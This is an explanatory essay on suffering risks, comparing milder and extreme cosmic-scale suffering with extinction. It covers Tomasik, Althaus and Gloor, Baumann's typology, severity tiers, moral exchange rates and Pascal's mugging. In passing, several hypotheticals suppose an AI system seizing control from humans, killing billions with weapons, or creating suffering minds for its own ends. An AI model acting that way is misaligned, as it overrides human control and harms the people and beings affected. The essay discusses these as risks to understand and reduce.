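# Milder and extreme suffering risks: how severe each would be and how probable each is

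## Suffering risks and how they differ from extinction

According to one view of the long-term future, milder suffering risks are probable enough to matter, though we should not expect them to happen, and extreme suffering risks are unlikely.

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a cosmic scale, far beyond everything that people and animals on Earth have experienced so far. Even the milder s-risks meet this definition, and they are mild only compared with the extreme ones. In the milder cases, a large civilisation causes astronomical suffering as a limited by-product of other aims. In the extreme cases, someone deliberately uses large amounts of resources to produce intense suffering.

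The idea dates from around 2011, when Brian Tomasik argued in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that the total amount of suffering would more probably rise than fall if humans or their descendants settled space. Settlers might carry wild animals to other planets. Scientists might simulate creatures in such detail that the creatures feel pain, and advanced computers might rely on small internal programs that resemble the pain circuits of a brain. Tomasik also allowed for causes that nobody has thought of yet. He proposed bargaining with the people who hope to settle space rather than fighting them. They would go ahead, and in return they would give more weight to preventing suffering.

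The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours guessed in its profile *'S-risks'* (2022) that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on suffering risks (s-risks). Two organisations make them their main focus. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, mainly how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), it also reported experiments on how language models pick up malicious personas in training, and asked donors for $400,000. The Center for Reducing Suffering works on s-risks and on suffering-focused ethics, the family of moral views that put reducing suffering ahead of creating happiness. It relies entirely on individual donations, and according to its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), $200,000 would support the equivalent of three full-time staff. Most of the arguments about s-risks therefore come from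 a small group of people, many of whom took up the subject because they already gave priority to reducing suffering.

### What counts as a suffering risk

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor gave the standard definition in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They defined suffering risks, or s-risks, as risks of events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". By "significant" they meant relative to the expected future suffering that our actions can affect, which excludes suffering in regions of the universe that nobody can ever reach.

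Later writers mostly use a looser definition. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, required severe suffering that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far, and 80,000 Hours uses nearly the same test. This test is easier to apply because one doesn't first have to estimate how much suffering lies ahead.

The two wordings can give different answers. Suppose we expect a huge future civilisation to contain a good deal of suffering, and some event adds a thousandth to the total, which is still far more suffering than Earth has ever seen. The event is an s-risk under the looser wording, but probably not under the 2016 wording, because it barely changes what we already expected.

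How probable s-risks seem also depends on how the term is defined. 80,000 Hours thinks the future may well contain vastly more suffering than Earth has seen, simply because it may contain so many more individuals. If the term covers only outcomes worse than human extinction, 80,000 Hours guesses that they are very unlikely, much less likely than extinction itself. Two people who agree on how likely each possible future is can therefore disagree about whether s-risks are likely, because they define the term differently.

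*A typology of s-risks* (Tobias Baumann, 2018) requires a suffering risk to involve several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more suffering than exists today. Factory farming falls short of this threshold, even though the meat industry was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020, a figure that Anthony DiGiovanni cites in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*.

### Existential risk is a different category

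Existential risk is the older and better-known term. Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. Existential risks affect all of humanity, and humanity cannot recover from them. He defined them as risks where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

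The second half of the definition covers futures in which humans live on, though people often use the term as if it meant extinction. Bostrom's examples include a future where humanity survives but never develops any further, and another where an advanced civilisation slowly evolves away from everything we value. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by Hilary Greaves, gives another reason not to equate the term with extinction. Humanity will die out at some point anyway, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe has to lie in dying out too early.

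Bostrom's definition of existential risk does not mention suffering, so a future can be an s-risk, an existential risk, both or neither. Althaus and Gloor give an example of an s-risk that is not an existential risk: an event creates 10^25 unhappy beings (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. Most people would say that humanity had fulfilled its potential, because there would be ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one. Yet there would be more than a quadrillion times as many unhappy beings as there are people alive today. *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives an example of an existential risk that is not an s-risk. A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, keeps humans as "pets", which limits their growth but does not cause them immense suffering.

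| | Suffering risk | Not a suffering risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Existential risk** | A misaligned AI fills the universe with severe suffering | Humans die out and leave an empty universe, or live on as an AI's pets |
| **Not an existential risk** | 10^25 unhappy beings among 10^35 happy ones | A flourishing future with little suffering |

Max Daniel's 2017 talk *Why s-risks are the worst existential risks* conflicts with the bottom left cell, because it treats s-risks as a subclass of existential risk, separate from extinction risks. The disagreement depends on what "potential" means. If humanity's potential means a future free of severe suffering, then every s-risk destroys it and Daniel is right by definition. If it means the overall value that humanity could achieve, a small unhappy minority barely reduces it. Althaus and Gloor concede only that the future in their example would have been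 even better if those 10^25 beings had been happy. Their reading seems more useful for estimating probabilities, because it distinguishes severe suffering from the loss of humanity's potential, and either can happen without the other.

Whether a future full of suffering can be worse than no future at all is a moral question. Sotala and Gloor argue that it can, by analogy with individual lives. They cite a survey of hospital patients with severe illness, most of whom rated certain conditions, such as depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed, as worse than death. Sotala and Gloor acknowledge that the patients had mostly only imagined these conditions, so they also point to people who have chosen voluntary euthanasia over living on in such a state. This evidence supports the idea that some lives are worse than death, but we can't infer from it how many such lives would make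 a whole civilisation worse than extinction. Moral views differ a great deal on that question.

Preventing extinction does not by itself prevent s-risks. Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets over possible futures, where more tickets bring more chances of both a wonderful future and a terrible one. Human extinction would not rule out s-risks either. 80,000 Hours notes that an AI system that had killed all humans might go on developing technology, and that animals or digital minds could suffer in the world it built.

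### Why the numbers are so large

All of this depends on the future being able to hold enormous populations. Sotala and Gloor cite earlier estimates that a single star might support 10^25 minds and that humanity might eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If only one in a billion of the minds around one star led a hellish life, there would still be 10^16 sufferers, over a million for every person alive today.

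A figure like 10^25 assumes digital minds, which run on computers instead of brains. Tomasik explains that life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and that machines built to harvest more of it could support vastly more thinking. Whether a computer could suffer is an open question. DiGiovanni writes that the possibility follows from some theories of consciousness but is philosophically controversial. Someone who rejects it should cut these numbers drastically, though not necessarily to zero, since settlers could also fill other planets with ordinary animals.

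Technology makes both much better and much worse futures possible. DiGiovanni gives the example of the Industrial Revolution, which sharply accelerated economic growth but also led to factory farming, in which billions of animals suffer. More advanced technology will let anyone with a motive to cause or tolerate suffering do so on a larger scale. The future could still be good overall. Althaus and Gloor themselves think it correct to assume that expected future happiness exceeds expected future suffering, at least if one considers extreme happiness as good as extreme suffering is bad.

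### Three kinds of cause

Baumann sorts s-risks by what brings them about.

In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a side effect of an efficient way to reach a goal, and whoever uses that method either does not care or is unwilling to use a less efficient alternative. Factory farming is an existing example on a smaller scale. An economy that trained huge numbers of digital learners with signals they feel as pain might be large enough to be an s-risk.

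An agential s-risk comes from someone who wants to cause harm, such as a sadistic ruler who controls very advanced technology. Harm that results from revenge, hatred of an outgroup, or threats made in a war also counts.

A natural s-risk is a risk of suffering that no one causes. An example would be animals on a great many planets suffering from hunger, disease and predators, as wild animals do on Earth. If humans had brought the animals there, Baumann would call the s-risk incidental. He finds natural s-risks less worrying than the other kinds because we have seen no sign of life elsewhere and there is little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale.

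Sources disagree about the boundary between incidental and agential risks. 80,000 Hours lists indifference to other groups among the agential motives, while Baumann counts indifference as incidental. Baumann's division is better for judging probabilities, because indifference is common and the wish to cause as much suffering as possible is rare. A category that included both would make deliberate cruelty look more probable than it is. None of the three labels determines how severe an outcome would be.

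Baumann also warns that the examples are informed guesses. He thinks that together they may make up only a small fraction of s-risks, with the rest coming from developments we can't foresee, just as medieval scholars couldn't have foreseen the atomic bomb.

### Probability and expected value

The probability of an s-risk is a degree of belief, meaning how confident a well-informed person should be given the evidence available now. It cannot be a frequency, because nobody can count how often civilisations end up producing astronomical suffering. Decisions have to rest on the best estimate people have when they make them. Bostrom illustrates this kind of probability with the first atomic bomb test. Some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but nobody could be sure of it then, so in his view the test carried a real existential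 risk.

An expected value is the sum of the sizes of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. When the outcomes are measured by how much suffering they contain, this sum is the expected suffering.

Tomasik uses this method to ask whether it would be better for Earth's civilisation to settle space or to leave it to aliens, who might never come. Suppose that alien settlers would cause 1 unit of suffering and that humans acting on humane values would cause 0.5. But humans with these values might lose control to a rogue AI or to competition, in which case settlement would cause 1 unit. If the chance of losing control is 50%, the expected suffering from settlement by Earth is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If Earth's civilisation stays at home, the expected suffering is 1 multiplied by the probability that aliens come. So settlement by Earth causes less expected suffering only if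 that probability is above 75%, which Tomasik thinks is hard to defend. He acknowledges that the result depends heavily on the inputs, and he remains unsure which option is better.

The expected value of the future can differ from how the future is likely to turn out. Althaus and Gloor, for example, think that most of the future's expected happiness comes from a few unlikely scenarios with vast amounts of it, so the median future is less likely to be good than the average suggests.

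An extreme s-risk can account for more expected suffering than a milder one even if it is much less probable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a milder s-risk has a probability of 10% and a severity of 1, and an extreme one has a probability of 0.1% and a severity of 1,000. The milder risk contributes 0.1 to expected suffering and the extreme risk contributes 1, ten times as much. If the extreme outcome had a severity of only 50, it would contribute 0.05, and the milder risk would matter more.

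## How suffering risks are ranked by severity

Assigning one outcome a severity of 1 and another a severity of 1,000 is easier than saying what those numbers measure, because "severity" covers several quantities, and an outcome can score high on one and low on another.

### What goes into severity

The simplest measure is the total amount of suffering. If every sufferer is equally badly off, it is

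total suffering = number of beings × intensity × duration

where intensity is how bad an average moment feels and duration is how long each being suffers. If some beings are worse off than others, one works out intensity × duration for each being and adds up the results.

A million beings who suffer for a year therefore count the same as one being suffering equally badly for a million years. The formula also implies that enough mild headaches add up to more than one person's torture, which many people reject. Sotala and Gloor describe the view that minor pains, however many there are, never become worse than an instant of torture. Someone who holds this view can't rank outcomes by their totals and has to consider intensity separately. Sotala and Gloor also point out that future technologies might create states of mind worse than biology now allows, so the intensity scale may have to extend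 beyond anything we know.

Duration means time as the sufferer experiences it. Daniel's talk opens with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which Greta, a digital copy of a human mind, refuses to run her owner's smart home. An operator named Matt speeds up time for her, so she experiences many months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds.

The number of sufferers and the intensity and duration of their suffering don't depend on the size of the rest of the population, but the share of lives affected does. A hundred billion sufferers might be a future's whole population or a billionth of it, and the total suffering would be the same. The share matters to people who think happiness elsewhere can offset the suffering, while people who think one being's joy can't make up for another's agony have little reason to care about the share.

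These measures would give different results for a future with a thousand copies of today's Earth. Total suffering would be a thousand times as large as it is now, which comes close to the usual definition of an s-risk, but the intensity and the share would be the same as today. Anyone who thinks life on Earth is good on the whole would probably call this future good too.

### Bostrom's grid of scope and severity

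The best-known way of sorting large risks comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which describes a risk by its scope (the size of the population at risk) and its severity (how badly that population would fare). Probability is a third variable, which Bostrom leaves off his diagram of scope and severity.

Bostrom grades a risk's scope as personal, local, global, "trans-generational" (affecting numerous generations) or "pan-generational" (affecting all or almost all future generations). He grades its severity as imperceptible, endurable or "crushing", which means causing death or a permanent and drastic drop in quality of life. An existential risk is at least pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in severity. Bostrom also names a further level on each scale but does not explore either: "hellish" severity covers states much worse than death, and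 "cosmic" scope covers disasters that would destroy the potential for intelligent or self-aware life throughout the part of the universe that lies in our future.

Later writers filled in some of the empty cells. The table combines examples from Bostrom with a "hellish" column based on Sotala and Gloor and on Daniel.

| Scope | Endurable | Crushing | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Personal** | A stolen car | A fatal car crash | Long torture followed by death |
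| **Global** | Thinning of the ozone layer | A short-lived global tyranny | A global "hellscape" |
| **Pan-generational** | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential risks, including extinction | |
| **Cosmic** | | | Suffering risks |

Daniel defined s-risks as having the largest possible scope and the largest possible severity. To do this, he used "cosmic scope" to mean a threat to all sentient life in the universe, whereas Bostrom's article uses it for life that never comes to exist. His threshold for the worst severity is also lower than the word "hellish" suggests. He said s-risks are "roughly as severe as factory farming", because the life of a hen in a battery cage is so bad that it would be better not to bring her into existence.

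The grid works well for Daniel's purpose of explaining to a new audience how s-risks differ from extinction. It doesn't help rank s-risks against each other, because a galaxy of battery cages and a galaxy of torture chambers fall in the same cell. It also doesn't show the share of lives affected. Daniel's example of a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness would occupy the same cell if the happy three quarters were empty.

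Bostrom's scope axis also mixes how widely a harm spreads with how long it lasts. *A New Typology of Risks* (Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, 2015) separates the two. Ageing, for example, is global in space because it affects everyone, but it harms each generation rather than the human lineage, since the population as a whole doesn't grow old and die. The distinction is useful for s-risks because a cruel regime might control one planet for a billion years or a thousand planets for a century.

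### Names for worse and lesser outcomes

Some writers use a separate term for outcomes worse than extinction. Althaus and Gloor note that Bostrom has used "hyper-existential catastrophe". In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applies a similar term to artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities like those of humans). He defines a hyperexistential risk as any such AI whose outcome would be worse than "quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips". The paperclips stand for a future that contains nothing of value. Milder s-risks often fall outside this category, because many people would prefer a mostly happy universe with some suffering to a universe of paperclips.

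No term has caught on for the lower end. One suggestion from online discussions is to keep "s-risk" for astronomical suffering that makes the future bad overall, and to use "catastrophic suffering risk" when the suffering is very large but happiness still outweighs it. However, the new term sounds worse than "suffering risk" even though it means something less bad. A more serious problem is that suffering has no natural threshold like the one between ordinary disasters that humanity recovers from and those it never does. An amount of suffering just below any line we choose is almost as bad as an amount just above it.

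Sotala and Gloor come closest to a published scale, with three types of outcome:

- In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, a fraction of the population suffers so badly at some point that the total far exceeds all suffering in Earth's history.
- In a *net suffering outcome*, more people at some point live mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones.
- In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones even when one counts everybody who will ever live.

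The distinction between net and pan-generational outcomes is valuable because a terrible century may lead to a million good years. But both types count lives without considering how good or bad each one is. In Sotala and Gloor's simplified arithmetic, a happy life scores +1 and an unhappy one −1, so a life of torture scores the same as a life of steady gloom. A world with ten inhabitants, six of them unhappy, would also fit the definition of a net suffering outcome, though the amount of suffering would not be astronomical. The list also has no separate category for the outcomes DiGiovanni calls "the worst s-risks".

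### Three working tiers

There is no standard way to rank s-risks. The three tiers below are a working scheme for comparing milder outcomes with extreme ones, and none of the authors named so far has proposed them in this form.

In a **milder** s-risk, the suffering is astronomical but only a limited by-product of other aims, and most lives contain no intense suffering. Such a risk is close to Sotala and Gloor's astronomical suffering outcome.

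In a **severe** s-risk, intense suffering fills a large share of future lives. The share need not be more than half, but the total amount of suffering has to be astronomical, so the unhappy world of ten people does not qualify.

In an **extreme** s-risk, someone deliberately uses resources that are large by cosmic standards to produce intense suffering. An example is the whole output of a star, even if that is a small part of what the civilisation owns.

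An outcome in a higher tier does not always involve more total suffering than one in a lower tier. Suppose someone torments 10^25 minds around one star, while elsewhere an economy run without regard for suffering makes 10^31 minds suffer around a million stars. Even if each tormented mind suffers a thousand times as intensely, the economy causes a thousand times as much suffering in total. Extreme outcomes still belong at the top, partly because many people give special weight to torture and partly because an agent who wants suffering has no reason to stop at one star.

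The severity of suffering can vary independently of its cause, including whether someone inflicts it deliberately. An AI with no concern for suffering would create suffering minds "for even the slightest benefit" to its goals, as Althaus and Gloor put it, and if it spread through many galaxies, it could cause vast suffering as a by-product. Matt, by contrast, makes Greta suffer on purpose, but she is only one mind, and Daniel says that her story is not an s-risk.

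Purpose does affect how much suffering we should expect. A farmer keeps hens in cages because cages are cheap, and would have no reason to keep the cages if a painless method cost less. Someone who wants the hens to suffer would try to increase their number, the intensity of their pain and the length of their lives all at once. Deliberate use of resources to cause suffering is therefore a good marker for the top tier. Suffering that arises as a by-product would belong there too if it reached the same scale and intensity.

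### Hard cases

Althaus and Gloor separate s-risks from existential risks by describing a future with 10^25 unhappy beings and 10^35 happy ones. This future is the clearest example of a milder s-risk. It is an s-risk because so many beings suffer, but it ranks in the lowest tier because they are only one in ten billion. More intense suffering could change that ranking. A single star might support 10^25 minds, and if someone had reserved one for tormenting those beings, the outcome would be extreme even with the same numbers of happy and unhappy beings.

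If settlers took factory farming to ten other planets, each with a meat industry the size of Earth's, the suffering would fall short of the several orders of magnitude that Baumann requires. On a thousand planets it would roughly qualify, at least if wild animals are left out of the comparison. Although the suffering is a by-product, the outcome could be either severe or milder, depending on whose lives are counted in the share. Earth's industry kills 70 billion land animals each year, more than 500 for every child born. If each animal's life counts as much as a person's, intense suffering fills most of the lives on these planets and the outcome is severe. If animals count for much less than people, it is milder, and if they count for nothing, there is no s-risk. Most of the animals are chickens that live for only a few weeks, so their share is also much smaller if it is measured in years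 lived instead of lives.

The severity of a permanent cruel dictatorship on Earth would depend mostly on how long it lasted. A regime that ruled a population of eight billion, the same as today's, for 10,000 years would govern about a trillion lives, some ten times as many as humans have lived so far. That is horrifying, but "ten times" hardly counts as "vastly exceeding". Bostrom calculates that Earth could support at least 10^16 human lives if it had a population of a billion for another billion years. A dictatorship that lasted that long would govern about 100,000 times as many lives as there have been, and it would be a severe s-risk if most of them contained intense suffering.

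Even this result holds only if the comparison is limited to human suffering. All suffering on Earth so far includes that of animals over hundreds of millions of years, and even 10^16 miserable people might not stand out next to that. The dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe in any case. Greaves's examples of such catastrophes include a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world and keeps most future people in very low-welfare conditions. Even people living under the regime would be uncertain how severe it was because, as Greaves points out, someone judging it soon after it took power could not know whether it would be permanent.

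Simulations are harder to rank because the same simulation can belong in different tiers. Althaus and Gloor imagine an AI that simulates the ancient Earth for scientific purposes. If the simulated creatures can feel, a complete replay of Earth's history contains as much suffering as Earth has seen, and a thousand replays contain a thousand times as much, so the number of runs determines whether this is an s-risk. The tier depends on who else exists. If the universe is also full of happy people, the simulated sufferers might be a tiny minority and the outcome milder. If the AI has killed everyone outside the simulations, the simulated creatures are the whole population, and the outcome could easily be severe.

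When someone creates minds in order to torment them, the suffering is already at the top of the scale for intensity, so its severity depends on how many minds suffer and for how long. A sadist who torments a thousand digital victims for what feels to each of them like a million years commits a terrible crime, but the total is a billion years of suffering. Humanity lives through eight billion years of experience every calendar year. Only a fraction of that is suffering, and the victims' torment is far more intense, but it would still take vastly more minds or time to reach the scale of an s-risk. Torment on that scale belongs in the extreme tier, however happy everybody else is.

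### When a suffering risk is less bad than extinction

Sotala and Gloor argue that, according to many moral views, some suffering outcomes matter a great deal but are less bad than extinction. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), Sotala gives the example of a future with one galaxy of people in terrible pain and 500 galaxies of happy people. He says that some people would prefer this future to extinction, but that probably everyone would agree the suffering is well worth preventing.

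Whether the claim is true depends on the exchange rate, which is how much happiness it takes, on a given moral view, to outweigh a given amount of suffering. Let H be the total happiness in a future, S the total suffering, and k the number of units of happiness needed to outweigh one unit of suffering. The future is better than an empty universe if

H > k × S, or in other words H ÷ S > k.

Althaus and Gloor apply the same test to efforts to prevent extinction. Such efforts are good by a person's own values only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering is higher than that person's exchange rate.

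If every galaxy has the same population, and each sufferer is as miserable as each happy being is happy, the examples give these thresholds:

| Future | Happy beings per sufferer | Worse than an empty universe if k is above |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel's universe, three quarters happy | 3 | 3 |
| Sotala's 500 happy galaxies and one in pain | 500 | 500 |
| Althaus and Gloor's 10^35 happy and 10^25 unhappy beings | 10^10 | 10^10 |

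The assumption of equal intensity matters a lot. If each of the 10^25 beings suffered a thousand times as intensely as the average happy being enjoyed life, the last threshold would drop from ten billion to ten million.

Classical utilitarians, who aim at the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, have an exchange rate of 1. For them, all three futures in the table are better than extinction. So is a future in which someone torments the minds around one star while ten billion equally crowded stars are full of happy people, even though that outcome is in the extreme tier. They usually draw the line between better and worse than extinction within the severe tier, at the point where the suffering of the miserable outweighs the happiness of everyone else. Sotala and Gloor add that classical utilitarians could accept a temporary net suffering outcome if it made possible a much larger number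 of happy lives later, but would want to avoid a pan-generational one under all circumstances.

The more happiness someone requires to outweigh a given amount of suffering, the milder the outcomes they will consider worse than an empty universe. Someone who requires a thousand units of happiness for each unit of suffering would prefer an empty universe to Sotala's 501 galaxies, but would still accept the future with 10^35 happy beings.

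Some moral views have no finite exchange rate between happiness and suffering. One is that nothing can counterbalance torture-level suffering, so one tortured being is in principle enough to make any future worse than an empty one. If the 10^25 beings are merely unhappy, happiness elsewhere can still outweigh their suffering. Another view is that happiness is only the absence of suffering, which Sotala and Gloor trace to Epicureanism and Buddhism. Creating happy beings then adds nothing to the value of a future, so H is zero and any suffering makes the future worse than an empty one.

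Others hold that it is good to make existing people happy but not to create new happy people. On this view, the 10^35 happy beings add little to the future's value if they would otherwise never have existed. Extinction can still be very bad because it kills people who are alive now and want to go on living. So someone who rejects the usual argument for a huge future population can still think extinction is worse than some s-risks.

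H and S also need a common unit before anyone can divide one by the other, and choosing that unit is partly a moral judgement. Althaus and Gloor report that some notable effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, estimated the ratio of future happiness to suffering at 1,000,000 to 1. They consider this much too high, and add that such ratios seem meaningless unless one also says how happiness and suffering compare.

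Extinction, as a point of comparison, also varies in severity. *Not all extinctions are equal* (Akova, 2026) compares ten ways humanity might end by how much suffering they involve, whether people consent, whether anyone planned the result, whether the decision was legitimate and whether it is reversible. In one, a misaligned AI takes control of weapons and billions of people die in agony. In another, the last people face a bleak future after ecological collapse and choose a painless death. These differences could decide a choice between two kinds of extinction. They matter much less in a comparison with s-risks, because eight billion painful deaths involve far less suffering than could occur around a single star, which might support 10^25 minds.

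Human extinction can also involve an s-risk. Daniel points out that an AI making paperclips might run simulations of sentient beings or use worker programs that suffer. Such a future could be worse than one in which humanity survives with a milder s-risk.

For these reasons extinction is a poor boundary between tiers. Greaves makes a related point about defining existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature extinction. This definition picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is itself very bad, which people who give strong priority to reducing suffering may deny. Two people with exchange rates of 1 and 1,000 will disagree about whether Sotala's 501 galaxies are better than nothing. They can still agree on how many beings are in pain, how intense the pain is and what share of all lives it fills, and therefore on which tier the outcome belongs to.

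## What it means for an outcome to be likely enough to matter but not the default

Someone who thinks that milder s-risks are likely enough to matter but not the default believes they are too probable to ignore, but doesn't expect them to happen. Both parts of this view need explaining, because people use "default" in several senses and disagree about which probabilities are small enough to ignore.

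### Senses of "default"

Sometimes "the default" just means the most probable outcome, but which outcome that is depends on how finely one divides up the future. If "no s-risk" counts as one outcome, it may well be the most probable. If one splits it into extinction by pandemic, extinction by war, a stagnant civilisation, a flourishing one and so on, each part may be less probable than a milder s-risk, even though the future is no different. Asking whether an outcome is more likely than not avoids this problem.

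"The default" can also mean what happens if nobody makes a special effort to change course. A doctor who calls an infection fatal by default means that it kills untreated patients, even if nearly every patient gets treatment and recovers. People also often speak of the default given some earlier event, such as an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans.

The same outcome can be the default in some of these senses and not in others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI takeover has an 80% chance of happening if nobody works to prevent it and a 10% chance if people do, and that there is a 90% chance that they will. If a takeover happens, there is a 70% chance that a milder s-risk follows, and without a takeover there is no s-risk.

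| Probability of a milder s-risk (invented) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Given an AI takeover | | 70% |
| If nobody makes an effort | 0.8 × 0.7 | 56% |
| Overall | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 11.9% |

In this example, the milder s-risk is likely after a takeover, and also if nobody makes an effort, but by far the most probable outcome overall is that it never happens.

For deciding what to do, the most useful sense of "default" is the outcome to expect without special effort, because we need to know what is at stake in making that effort. The view that milder s-risks are not the default is harder to defend in this sense, since their probability would have to stay below 50% even without special effort. This test is a little vague because people already make some effort, for example through animal welfare laws, and one has to decide whether to count it.

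The probability of a milder s-risk also depends on how the term is defined. *AI alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage in reducing s-risks* describes an older definition that covered even a galaxy-wide utopia where people still had occasional headaches. Under that definition, a milder s-risk would be close to the default once humanity settles the galaxy, since a population that large would be very unlikely to avoid every headache. The researchers who introduced the term later changed the definition, partly because readers took them to mean that the whole utopia should be prevented.

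### Conditional and unconditional probability

The 70% in the example is a conditional probability, which means the probability of one thing given that another has happened. The 11.9% is unconditional. To get from one to the other, one multiplies the conditional probability by the probability of the condition, and then adds whatever the other routes contribute:

P(s-risk) = P(takeover) × P(s-risk given takeover) + P(no takeover) × P(s-risk given no takeover)

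People can easily mistake a conditional probability for the overall risk. Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) cites a 2018 survey of AI experts about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The experts gave such machines a 5% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and a 50% chance of existing by 2061. If the 5% applies whenever the machines arrive, the probability that they arrive by 2061 and lead to an extremely bad outcome is 2.5%, half the figure that people would probably quote. The survey is old and did not ask about s-risks, but forecasts of s-risks need the same multiplication.

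The conditional probability can itself depend on further conditions. *Why does any particular AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?* raises the possibility that a single AI takes over and has little interest in consciousness or suffering, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Such a takeover would not lead to astronomical suffering if no other agents remained whose wishes the AI had to consider. So someone who thinks a takeover is likely still needs a view about the AI's goals before concluding that an s-risk is likely too.

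### Pascal's mugging

The lower limit is harder to define. Someone who simply maximises expected value has no lower limit, because they count every probability above zero in proportion to its size. The trouble is that a promise of a large enough benefit can then outweigh any amount of disbelief.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates the problem with a mugger who has forgotten his gun and asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal refuses. He thinks there might be a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times the money, but a much lower chance of getting back 2,000 times as much. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra days of happy life for the wallet. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^-16). The expected gain is 10^18 ×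 10^-16 = 100 happy days, and the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so he hands it over.

The name comes from a 2007 blog post by Yudkowsky. He worried that an AI that calculated strictly might base everything it did on tiny probabilities like these, where a person would just dismiss the offer.

The mugger in Pascal's mugging could threaten vast suffering instead of promising happiness, and the arithmetic would be the same, so people who worry about s-risks have to answer the objection that they are falling for such a mugging. That objection only works if the probability is tiny. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* complains that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. The case for buying fire insurance would also fit that description, and few people think buying it is irrational.

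### Ignoring very small probabilities

One way to refuse the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends this policy however much is at stake. The policy requires a cut-off, and Kosonen describes three proposals. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the probability that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that possibility. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the probabilities that a man of 47 and a man of 37 would die within 24 hours, which he thought would worry nobody. Monton's cut-off is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the probability of a fair coin landing tails 50 times in a row. Monton considers the choice subjective within reason.

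Buffon's cut-off is about 200 billion times as high as Monton's, and each had a sensible reason for his choice. Whether a risk falls below a cut-off also depends on the period it covers. A constant risk of 1 in 10,000 per day adds up to about 3.6% per year, and many people who ignore the daily risk buy life insurance because of the yearly one.

Someone can also push any outcome below the cut-off by describing it in more detail. Kosonen gives the example of extinction by an asteroid on 4 January 2055 between 13:00 and 14:00. Extinction in any particular hour has a negligible probability, so a person who ignores each hour separately ends up ignoring asteroid risk altogether. The same would happen to s-risks if one considered each planet, year and species of sufferer separately. No way of dividing up the outcomes seems obviously right.

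In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2020) show why any cut-off has a drawback. Their main example is about years of happy life, but they note that it also works for misery. Suppose you face one year of misery for certain. Someone replaces it with ten years at a probability of 99.9%, then with a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each change seems to make things worse, since it multiplies the misery by ten and barely lowers its probability. After 50,000 changes, you face 10^50,000 years of misery with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21. If every change made things worse, this remote possibility must be worse than the certain year.

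Anyone who rejects that conclusion must either accept that at some point a tiny drop in probability makes up for any increase in misery, however large, or deny that A must be worse than C if A is worse than B and B is worse than C. People who use a cut-off accept such a point, but Beckstead and Thomas stress that probability has no natural boundary between "high" and "low" where the cut-off could go. They think their objections to this kind of timidity are, if anything, stronger for bad outcomes than for good ones. Letting remote possibilities dominate every decision is also hard to accept, and in *Tiny probabilities of great value* Kosonen considers the debate inconclusive.

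The source of a small probability may also matter. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes low objective chances, such as the chance of 50 tails in a row, from low degrees of belief that reflect uncertainty about what the world is like. Probabilities of s-risks are degrees of belief, so an argument for ignoring a tiny chance of winning a fair lottery doesn't automatically apply to them.

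### Are suffering risks above the cut-off?

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* accepts that it may be reasonable to ignore extremely small probabilities, but argues that s-risks are more probable than that, because they could come about in several independent ways and because deliberate, incidental and natural causes have all produced mass suffering before. An s-risk would need these causes to operate on a larger scale, whereas the mugger in the Pascal's mugging thought experiment claims magical powers unlike anything Pascal has seen. New technology could increase the scale and might also create new causes, and a larger population would make it easier for suffering to reach the threshold for an s-risk.

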